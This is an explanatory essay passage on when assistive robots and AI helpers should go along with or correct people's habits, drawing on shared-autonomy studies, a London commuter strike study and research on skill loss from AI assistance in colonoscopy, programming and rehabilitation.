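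Larcom and colleagues followed 18,113 people who travelled every weekday morning, and compared those whose journeys the strike had disrupted with those who had travelled as usual. Among people who had made exactly the same trip every morning before the strike, the share who had changed their trip a week after it ended was between 1.2 and 5.4 percentage points higher in the disrupted group. The range reflects different ways of deciding whose journey had been disrupted. They consider the highest figure the most accurate, because the other definitions probably put some disrupted commuters in the wrong group.

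The old routes were open again, so people who stayed with a new one presumably preferred it. Some may have saved time, and others found a quieter train or a better place to buy breakfast. The disrupted group as a whole, including those who went back to their old routes, saved an average of about 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip.

The break-even formula also applies here. On the strike days, the disrupted commuters' trips took 4.5 minutes longer on average, so over four trips they lost 18 minutes, or 1,080 seconds. With a saving of 20 seconds per trip, the group as a whole would recover this after 54 trips, or 27 working days. Larcom and colleagues assumed that the benefits would last four years and concluded that the strike had probably saved commuters more time than they lost.

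These sums are rough. If only one commuter in twenty gained anything, an average saving of 20 seconds means that each of them saved nearly seven minutes per trip, which is a lot on a 32-minute journey. The records also end on 15 February, so nobody knows how many people kept their new routes for four years. And about 19 in 20 of the disrupted commuters lost their 18 minutes without finding a better route. A helper that blocked everyone's usual method in the hope of teaching a few of them something would also slow down the rest for no benefit, and would have to justify that to them.

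Larcom and colleagues also examined why people hadn't found the better routes before. The Underground map distorts distances, so stations a short walk apart can look far from each other. The lasting changes tended to be larger among people who lived or worked where the map was more distorted, which suggests that they had lacked information. The effort of looking for a better route can't easily explain the rest. They estimated that not exploring would have been sensible only for a commuter who valued the trouble of trying one new route for one day at more than £380. They kept the main conclusions in the version they published in 2017.

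The strike forced people to learn this, but a helper that already knows the better route can simply tell them. That may not be enough, since many of these commuters probably could use online journey planners and still hadn't found their best route. Instead of only telling a commuter about the new route, the helper could suggest she try it once, on a morning when she has time to spare. If she doesn't like it, she has lost a few minutes and can go back to her usual train the next day.

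## Deciding when to insist and when to give way

The commuter can ignore a suggestion about a new route, and the helper can drop the subject. A robot that shares a task with someone can't always stay neutral. If a man pushes his joystick towards the left-hand bottle and the robot has reason to prefer the right-hand one, the arm can only go one way. The robot can keep heading right in case he changes his mind, or it can go left with him. The better choice depends partly on how willing he is to switch, which the robot learns mainly by going against his choice.

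### How a person and a robot share control

Steering a robot arm with a joystick alone can be slow and tedious, because the arm can move in more ways than the joystick can express. In shared autonomy, the robot estimates from the person's input what he is trying to reach. One common method then blends its own command with his:

movement = (1 − w) · person's command + w · robot's command

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the robot contributes. If both commands point at the same bottle, blending helps the arm reach it. If they are equally strong and point in opposite directions, they cancel at w = 0.5 and the arm stands still.

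Some systems adjust the robot's share of control during a task. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a method for steering mobile robots, gives little help in open space and more when the robot is about to hit something or reach its predicted goal.

Researchers can also measure how far the two commands diverge. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) defines disagreement as one minus the average cosine of the angle between them. This gives 0 when the person and the robot push the same way, 1 when they push at right angles and 2 when they push in opposite directions. In the user study, participants steered a robot arm towards items on a desk, and in some runs a sound signalled them to change targets midway. A robot that has settled on the old target will then push the wrong way. A high score doesn't show who is mistaken, since the person may have a worse goal,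 a new goal or a goal the robot has guessed wrongly.

Many shared-autonomy systems assume that the person has chosen the right goal and that the robot only has to infer it. Nikolaidis and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their robot also estimates whether the person would accept a better goal.

### Learning how willing someone is to switch

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed the bounded-memory adaptation model, a simple account of what people do after disagreeing with a robot. The person switches to the robot's way with probability α, called their adaptability, and otherwise carries on as before. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches after a single disagreement.

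"Bounded memory" is the assumption that people react to the last few steps rather than to the whole interaction. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the memory can be too short. A pilot study with 30 people used a memory of one step, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept swapping plans. When someone returned to her original plan, the robot took this as a sign that she was adapting to it. The researchers used three steps in the main experiment, which solved the problem for that task.

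A new person's α is unknown, so the robot assigns a probability to each of several possible values. It multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α when the person persists and by α when he switches, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with five equally likely values:

| Possible α | At the start | He persists once | He persists twice | He switches at once |
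|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 3% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average α | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

One refusal halves the average, and a second brings it down to 0.17. In practice the robot's estimate is less certain than this, because joystick input is noisy. A push to the left may mean the man wants the left-hand bottle or is correcting an overshoot. The robot in the bottle study therefore keeps a second set of probabilities for which bottle he wants, and updates both sets together.

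### When insisting is worth the disagreement

Nikolaidis and colleagues gave their robot 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the worse one. They subtracted 0.32 for each step in which the robot and the person pursued different bottles. This penalty represents lost trust, which might lead someone to stop using the robot. All three numbers are design choices, and nobody measured how much a step of disagreement bothers people.

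A simplified calculation shows how these numbers work against each other. It ignores discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, and assumes that the robot insists until the man switches. If he switches with probability α after each disagreement, the robot should expect 1/α disagreements. Its expected gain from insisting is then

(11 − 10) − 0.32 / α

This is positive when α is above 0.32, which means the robot expects fewer than about three steps of disagreement.

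| α | Expected steps of disagreement | Expected penalty | Net gain from insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.64 | +0.36 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.43 | +0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | +0.68 |

The robot can insist for one more step and then give way, rather than insisting until the man switches. That step loses 0.32 whatever happens and gains 1 if he switches, so it is worth taking when the average α in the robot's estimate is above 0.32. For a stranger, the robot uses the starting probabilities in the earlier table, which give an average of 0.50, so it should insist once. If he persists, the average falls to 0.25 and the robot should go left with him.

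The full model plans a whole sequence of moves and reduces the penalty when the person can't tell which bottle the robot is heading for. From the starting position, a move straight ahead leads towards both bottles. The person would give each a 50% chance, so the penalty is only 0.16. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe the robot starting this way to see whether the person keeps pushing left.

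Moving ahead first can lead the robot to override people who never switch. In simulations, some of these people also began by moving forward. By the time the robot had inferred that they wouldn't adapt, the arm was already close to the better bottle, so the robot took it. Whether the robot gives way to someone who insists can therefore depend on where the arm is.

The full model is also very sensitive to the penalty. Nikolaidis (2017) varied it in simulations for a doctoral thesis, also called *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot ignored the user and always went to the better bottle when the penalty was below 0.32, but nearly always followed the user when it was 0.45 or more. The simplified formula predicts a much more gradual change, with the threshold for α rising from 0.32 to 0.45. The short trip is one likely reason for the difference. Even someone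 who never switches can disagree only until the arm reaches a bottle, so a small enough penalty can't add up to more than the extra point. Nikolaidis suggests varying the penalty during a task, or having the robot estimate the person's trust directly.

These calculations assume the robot knows which bottle is better. Suppose it is only 80% sure, and that switching loses one point if it is wrong. The expected gain from a switch falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the threshold for α rises to 0.32 / 0.6, or about 0.53. That is above the starting average of 0.50, so the robot shouldn't steer towards the other bottle even once with a stranger, though it may still have good reason to mention it.

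### What people did with the bottles

To test the model, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 51 people from the local community, who used a joystick and a robot arm to clear two bottles off a table. After some practice, each participant said which bottle they wanted the arm to take first. The researchers then made the other bottle the better one to take first. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

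| Robot | What happened | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Always went to the better bottle | The arm took the better bottle every time, whatever people did | Significantly lower than with the adapting robot |
| Adapted to the person | 9 of 16 people steered to the better bottle in the last trial | 3.94 on average |
| Followed the person | 15 of 17 people steered to the worse bottle in all three trials | The highest of the three, but not significantly higher than with the adapting robot |

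The adapting robot clearly changed what people did, since only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to its behaviour. It also got people to the better bottle and lost less of their trust than the robot that ignored them.

The trust results are weaker evidence than they look. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the adapting robot and the one that followed, because the two groups had only 16 and 17 people. The researchers also told these two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the third group, whose robot never followed a conflicting input. If that group wasn't warned, surprise may explain some of its distrust.

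The experiment also provides little evidence about habits. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and participants had no stated reason to prefer either one. The researchers assigned the better bottle after hearing each person's choice, so everyone was "wrong" by design and the robot that ignored people was guaranteed the top score. Giving up a choice you made a minute ago between two similar bottles is much easier than giving up a way of clearing the table that you've used for years. On the other hand, people might switch more readily if they had a real reason to, such as seeing that a bottle is too heavy for the robot's arm.

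People who switched may not have changed their minds, either. A person who sees the arm going right may push right just to get the job done. Twelve of the 16 people with the adapting robot steered to the better bottle at least once, but only nine did so in the last trial. So at least three people tried the robot's choice and then went back to their own.

### When disagreement stops the work

In the earlier study by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 69 people worked online with videos of a robot called HERB to carry a table through a door. They clicked buttons to choose which way to rotate the table, which moved only if they and the robot chose the same direction. The better direction had the robot facing the door, where its sensor could detect the exit. The researchers encouraged people to prefer the other direction by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way.

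With a robot that adapted to them, 57% of people ended up doing the task the better way, compared with 26% with a robot that had first swapped roles with them to learn their preference. A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to switch in order to finish. People rated this robot less trustworthy than the adapting one, although they were about as satisfied with the teamwork. One person called it "stubborn" for not letting them turn the table the way that took the least work. Others made excuses for the robot, guessing that it couldn't move backwards.

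The researchers scored the two ways by how well the robot could see the door, but the person who complained cared about their own effort, which the scoring left out. A robot that treats such a person as merely unadaptable will eventually give way, but it will never learn that its idea of "better" was incomplete.

### Telling people what to do, and telling them why

In both experiments the robot could try to persuade the person only by moving. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) repeated the table task with a robot that could also speak. The better way earned 20 points and the worse way 15, and each step of delay multiplied the value of the reward by 0.9. After two wasted steps, the better way is still worth 20 × 0.9² = 16.2 points, but after three it is worth only 14.6, less than the 15 points for accepting the worse way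 at once. Insisting is therefore worthwhile only if the deadlock lasts no more than about two steps, so a sentence that ends it sooner is valuable.

The 151 online participants worked with one of three robots. One could give an instruction, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." Another could say, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The third didn't speak. Everyone in the first group ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 79% in the second and 60% in the third. Some people switched after the first disagreement, before the robot had said anything, so the 100% doesn't mean that everyone obeyed an instruction. But the first group's rate was higher than each of the others by a statistically significant margin, while the second and third groups didn't differ significantly.

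Trust was about the same with the instructing robot as with the silent one. The researchers couldn't show this for the robot that claimed to know best, and many people doubted its claim. One participant wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me." In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot dropped the words "I think" and said it knew the best way. 90% adapted, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and people still doubted the claim.

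Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people had no way to check whether the robot knew best, and may have found it rude to hear this without a reason. By contrast, a driver whose car brakes and announces an obstacle ahead can look up and see it. The researchers propose testing a more informative sentence, such as one explaining that the robot can't see the door with its forward camera. That would be a proper suggestion, whereas a robot that says "I know best" is asking people to defer without telling them anything about the table.

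The instruction's success also calls for caution, because people were following a stranger's robot in a short online task and had little to lose by going along. An instruction that everyone follows is valuable if the robot is right, but if the robot is wrong, nobody will expose the mistake by resisting.

A robot can also let people see the problem for themselves. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that sometimes fails on purpose early in a repeated task. Someone who watches it knock a bin off the table will move the bin next time, and someone who watches it fail to lift a full bottle may empty the bottle first. In the model, a person who sees a robot action has some probability of learning its consequences, and then responds as well as they can. Teams with this robot did better than teams whose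 robot was designed on the assumption that people either copy its whole plan or learn nothing.

Failing early makes sense for the same reason as learning a hotkey early, because more rounds remain to make up for the initial loss. But a deliberate failure that looks like an accident misleads the person about why it happened. In someone's kitchen, where the bin might hold glass, the robot would do better to say that it can't lift the full bottle.

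### Giving way only to people who push

A robot that estimates α gives way to people who keep pushing and gets its own way with people who yield. If the robot is right, the people who yield are better off, since they get the goal worth 11 points. If it is wrong, only they are worse off.

People sometimes yield to a robot for reasons other than seeing that it has a point. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, had 43 people repeat the table task and asked them beforehand how much they trusted the robot and how confident they were in their own ability. People who trusted the robot more and themselves less were more likely to adapt. The robot therefore tends to prevail with people who doubt themselves, whether or not their original plan was sound.

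The two groups also learned different things about the robot. After the first part of the experiment, the researchers reset the robot's estimates, so it began by pushing for the better way again. Everyone who had adapted before did so again, but only 13% of those who had persisted now switched. The researchers had expected that giving way would build trust and that trust would make people more willing to adapt later. Trust did rise among those who had persisted, but it didn't make them more willing to adapt, because the robot's concession had shown them that their own way worked.

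In another experiment, 58 people carried the table with the robot, HERB, and then had to pass it in a hallway. Of those who had persisted with the table, 79% persisted again. One explained that HERB "would eventually figure it out," so "I stood my ground." People who had adapted with the table had never seen the robot give way, and in the hallway they split evenly between adapting and persisting. Some of those who now persisted said they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right. Adaptability in one task only weakly predicted adaptability in the next, so a robot shouldn't assume that someone who adapted to it once will do so in a different task.

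Inferring persistence from a joystick is also a problem for people with disabilities. The man with limited use of his arms may stop pushing left because his hand is tired, but the model would count this as a switch and raise its estimate of α, making the robot less likely to give way next time. A stronger person with the same preference would keep pushing and get the left-hand bottle.

The designer could reduce this unfairness by telling everyone how to make the robot give way. A button or a spoken "no, this one" would take no more effort than agreeing, and would work equally well for timid and stubborn people. The robot would probably steer fewer people to the better goal. In the bottle study, people with the adapting robot were warned that it might not follow their inputs, but not that it would give way if they kept pushing. Some of the nine who ended on the better bottle might have kept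 their own choice if they had known this, in which case the robot hadn't persuaded them.

The robot should also treat a person's persistence as evidence about the goal. In the model, a refusal lowers α but leaves the 11 and the 10 unchanged, so the person's firmness doesn't count as evidence that he is right. Milli and colleagues' safeguard, which makes a robot more obedient when someone's orders don't fit its model of her values, suggests a better response. If the man refuses the right-hand bottle every day, the robot should become less confident that the right-hand bottle is better and ask him about it.

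### Adapting first and asking only when stuck

The robots in the bottle and table experiments first test whether the person will give way. The robot in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* starts by adapting to the person and asks for cooperation only if it gets stuck.

The robot works out in advance a set of plans that would complete its task, and the kinds of cooperation each would need from the person. At each turn it picks at random from the moves these plans allow, so if one approach fails, it will try another when the same situation comes up again.

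In a demonstration, a person and a real robot arm take turns placing and removing blocks on a grid of nine squares. The robot's task is to keep returning to arrangements where at least four squares are full and no two full squares share a side. If the person is trying to fill a diagonal, the robot can build its arrangement around that diagonal. If the person keeps placing blocks that prevent every such arrangement, the robot displays a request to remove one.

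When the frequency of the person's obstructive moves exceeds a threshold set by the designer, the robot keeps giving feedback until the frequency falls below that threshold. It always warns about moves that would make the task impossible. The method guarantees that the robot will complete its task if the person eventually does what it asks.

The researchers also tested the method in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game for studying teamwork. The robot and its partner each had a soup recipe that the other didn't know. When the recipes were the same, the robot never needed to ask for anything. When one soup could satisfy both recipes, frequent requests raised the share of soups that did to as much as 95%. When the recipes conflicted, a threshold of 0.07 led the two to take turns, so each got its own soup about half the time.

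The partner in the cooking game was a program that chose its moves according to fixed probabilities. These results show that the method can coordinate two sets of goals, but not whether a person would find the requests reasonable or start ignoring them after a while.

The planner also addresses a different problem from the one most inefficient habits pose. It asks for a change because the person is blocking the robot's task, and doesn't consider whether the change would be good for the person. If a man always clears the left-hand bottle first, the robot would ask him to change only if that order stopped it from finishing. This is a sensible default for small habits because it leaves people alone when little is at stake, but it would be a poor rule for a habit that harms the person without getting in the robot's way, such as lifting heavy pans with a bad back.

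### What people say about robots that resist them

Newer studies of shared autonomy mostly test how well a robot recognises a person's goal and helps with it. They are less informative about when a robot should oppose a goal it has recognised correctly, but they show how resistance feels to the person operating the robot.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people tried a new shared-autonomy method, two existing ones and unassisted direct control. Eleven preferred the new method, which they rated as better at identifying their goal, and one preferred direct control. Participants complained that one of the existing methods "often resisted their inputs" and that the other kept interrupting with wrong guesses. Participants in the *Robot Trajectron V2* user study similarly complained of a robot that seemed to have a mind of its own and sometimes didn't follow their commands.

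A robot that resists because it has guessed wrong may feel the same to the person as one that resists because it knows better. People will therefore have less patience with a robot that often misreads them, even when it has a good reason to disagree. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more errors. A robot should be able to tell reliably which bottle the person wants before a designer lets it insist on a better one.

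People may not prefer a robot that saves them effort. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of a robot with full autonomy over three weeks. The autonomous robot took significantly less effort to use, but at the end people were, on average, more satisfied with manual control. Three weeks of use is a better guide to daily life with a robot than three trials with two bottles, and the result suggests that the robot should weigh the value of steering for oneself as well as the value of reaching the better goal.

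## Checking what repeated help does to the person's skill

A robot that picks the right bottle every time and gives way when its user insists can still leave him worse off after a year, because he no longer steers as well without it. Researchers use the term "skill atrophy" for this decline in a person's unaided ability when a helper does part of the work. A designer who measures only how well the person and the helper do together won't notice it.

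### How help can weaken a skill

The most obvious cause of skill loss is lack of practice. If the robot always lines up the gripper with the bottle, the man stops practising that movement.

Help can also hide the results of a person's own actions. Suppose a learner driver shares the steering with a car that contributes 80% of it. A bend needs the wheel turned by 10 degrees, but she turns it by 30. The car steers by 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 degrees and gets round safely. She has made an error of 20 degrees but seen the effects of an error of 4, so she may conclude that 30 degrees was about right. If she made the same turn without help, she would leave the road. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Proximal State Nudging* as a learner crediting a good result to her own incorrect input. They argue that people can connect results to their own actions only when the level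 of help is low.

Silent compensation can cause both problems. The pilots whose autopilot held the wings level against a fuel leak weren't balancing the aircraft themselves, and they couldn't feel that it needed balancing. Overriding can do the same. If a robot takes the better bottle whatever the man does with the joystick, he has no reason to work out which bottle is better, and he learns nothing from pushing the joystick because it has no effect.

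But the menu that greyed out its commands also overrode people, and it made them practise hotkeys. A plain menu that accommodates the worker's habit leaves her as good at using menus as before. The effect on skill depends on which part of the task the person still does and whether she can see the results of her own actions, so concern for skill isn't enough to decide whether a helper should fit in with a habit or correct it.

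*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends that designers decide which parts of an activity to leave to the person, rather than how much help to give or how much effort the help should require. A program that corrects spelling throughout a student's essay may not reduce her practice in arguing at all, while one that supplies the argument in a single sentence could remove that practice entirely.

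### Losing a skill and never gaining it

An expert may lose a skill after years of help, while a beginner who has help from the first day may never gain it, which medical educators call never-skilling. To detect a loss, an evaluator has to measure how well the same people perform without help, both before they start using the helper and after they have used it. Detecting never-skilling requires comparing people who learned with the helper to people who learned without it.

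The helper's own records rarely allow either comparison, because they mostly cover work done with help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point about data on AI use in general. Such data make it much easier to see how people use their existing abilities than whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning across society.

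### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

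Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

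The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063.

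Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits in ways that affected their work without AI.

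A change in where doctors look would fit that explanation. In a letter responding to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the image with AI assistance. They suggest that doctors start waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This shift is harmless only if doctors can still manage when the tool is absent or wrong.

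Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also raised a problem for trials of the AI. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI increased the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But if using AI makes doctors less careful when they work without it, the detection rate in the comparison group is lower than it would otherwise be, and the AI looks more useful than it is.

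*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer. The 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, and the trial measured the share that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

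| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it, though the results for the experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

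The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they might have improved in that time through ordinary practice. Without a comparison group that never used AI, a flat result could mean that the AI prevented this improvement. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

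Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies found different results because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI for good. That would make permanent loss of skill less of a concern, but a doctor whose AI fails for one afternoon might still do worse, because she has been relying on it all week, like the Polish doctors.

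Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster after the AI arrived, while those who found few showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", although doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, counts only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill and rates it a signal that needs further testing. The Polish study is a good reason for a clinic to test its own doctors without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experts permanently worse.

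### Learners who had help from the start

There is better experimental evidence that help can prevent learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

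InfoQ (2026) reported that programmers who used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how.

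Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
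| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts learned roughly as much as those without AI. People who had the AI deal with their errors were the slowest and learned the least, so the help didn't save them time. But these groups were very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

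This experiment measured a failure to gain a skill rather than the loss of one, because the participants didn't know Trio beforehand. It also tested them immediately, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used a task that people already knew something about. In their first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar and another solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

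Part of that gap may have come from excluding anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 problems, because people with the AI could reach that number without knowing any fractions. The second experiment therefore tested everyone without the AI beforehand. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%). It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

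In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for those who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but again people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

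People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just had more practice, and they saw the correct solution when they made a mistake. Liu and colleagues also think that people who get instant answers come to expect them, and so give up sooner when a problem takes effort. If so, a helper can make someone do less on her own even though she could still do as much if she kept trying.

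Other studies suggest that how people use help matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a period in which they could request AI help. Making the help cheaper led people to use it more, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It distinguishes programmers who use AI in place of practice from those who add it to practice, and notes that both groups can produce the same work but learn different amounts.

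Some learners may even benefit from starting with a helper. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality. This is weak evidence, because the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. A plausible explanation is that when the AI draws a box around a growth the trainee has overlooked, she sees what she missed, whereas she would stay unaware of the mistake if the helper silently compensated for it.

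### Leaving part of the work to the person

A simple way to preserve a skill is to switch the helper off now and then. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule routine work or simulations without AI, and that they track doctors' results with and without it separately. Simulations let doctors practise without giving any patient a less accurate examination.

Switching off the AI may not be enough, though. After the AI arrived, the Polish centres still did nearly half their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If the doctors had started waiting for the AI's marks, nothing on the screen would have shown them that they were doing so. Doctors would probably learn more from a practice session if someone showed them afterwards what they had missed.

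Another option is to keep the helper on but have it leave the thinking to the person. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a trial in which an AI tutor had students complete the reasoning steps themselves. These students learned more in less time than students in an active-learning classroom. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand over less of their thinking to AI assistants when they get metacognitive feedback, which draws attention to how they are thinking.

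Evaluators who test such remedies have to make sure that participants assigned to work without AI don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter instructions, about 25% still did. For the main study, the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Robots that help only as much as a patient needs

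In rehabilitation, help is meant to make the patient able to manage without it. A stroke patient may practise reaching with her arm attached to a robot that can move it for her. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) compares the robot's role to a teacher's and describes therapy in which the robot adjusts its help to the patient's engagement and performance.

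If a rehabilitation robot can complete every movement, patients tend to reduce their own effort and let the robot make up the difference. Eric Wolbrecht and colleagues observed this in a 2008 study of people who had had strokes. Researchers call this slacking, but it needn't be deliberate. One explanation is that the nervous system keeps reducing effort as long as the movement succeeds.

Assist-as-needed control counters slacking by making the robot reduce its effort too. In a simple version, the robot updates its force after each movement:

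F_next = f · F + g · e

F is the robot's force, e is how far the arm fell short of the target, and g sets how strongly the robot responds to a shortfall. The number f, between 0 and 1, is the share of its previous force the robot keeps. With f = 1, the force goes up whenever the patient falls short and never comes down. With f = 0.9, it drops by a tenth after every successful movement, so the patient has to do more.

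Suppose the patient's effort follows the same rule, with her own value of f. Once both have settled, each contributes a force of g · e / (1 − f). If they respond equally strongly to a shortfall and she keeps 90% of her effort from one movement to the next, a robot that keeps 99% will contribute ten times as much force as she does, while one that keeps 80% will contribute half as much. The robot therefore has to ease off faster than the patient.

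When Wolbrecht and colleagues made their robot reduce its force after accurate movements, patients contributed more. One drawback is that in this model the arm always settles slightly short of its target, because if it reached the target exactly, the robot and the patient would both reduce their force until it fell short. Patients who work harder during a session also won't necessarily reach better at home.

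### Finding out what a learner is ready to practise

Assist-as-needed control adjusts the amount of help but doesn't choose what the person should work on. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Z-COACH, a system that teaches people to drive a racing car in a simulator. It is based on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, the gap between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help.

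Z-COACH compares a driver's laps with and without shared control. For each skill, it calculates how much closer she came to an expert's driving with help, giving more weight to the parts of the track that need that skill. It then has her practise whichever of steering, braking and throttle control improved most with help. This needn't be the skill she finds hardest. A professional racing coach who watched videos of the drivers thought most of them should improve their throttle control before they tried to practise braking.

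When the car had contributed 80% of the control on the assisted laps, Z-COACH's rankings agreed with the coach's more than 90% of the time. They were much less accurate when based only on how badly people drove alone.

Thirty other participants practised for five minutes, either by themselves or with Z-COACH. Z-COACH kept 80% of every control except the one the driver was practising, which it left entirely to her. Average lap times then fell by 29 seconds with Z-COACH and 11 seconds with self-practice. The coached drivers also drove more smoothly and left their lane less often. But they had been told which skill to work on, so that advice may account for part of the benefit.

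Drivers found this kind of help more challenging than ordinary shared control, though about equally helpful. One driver struggled with the steering practice and didn't feel any better at it, but was sure afterwards that it had worked. So asking people during practice whether the help is useful may be a poor way to find out whether they are learning.

### Proximal State Nudging

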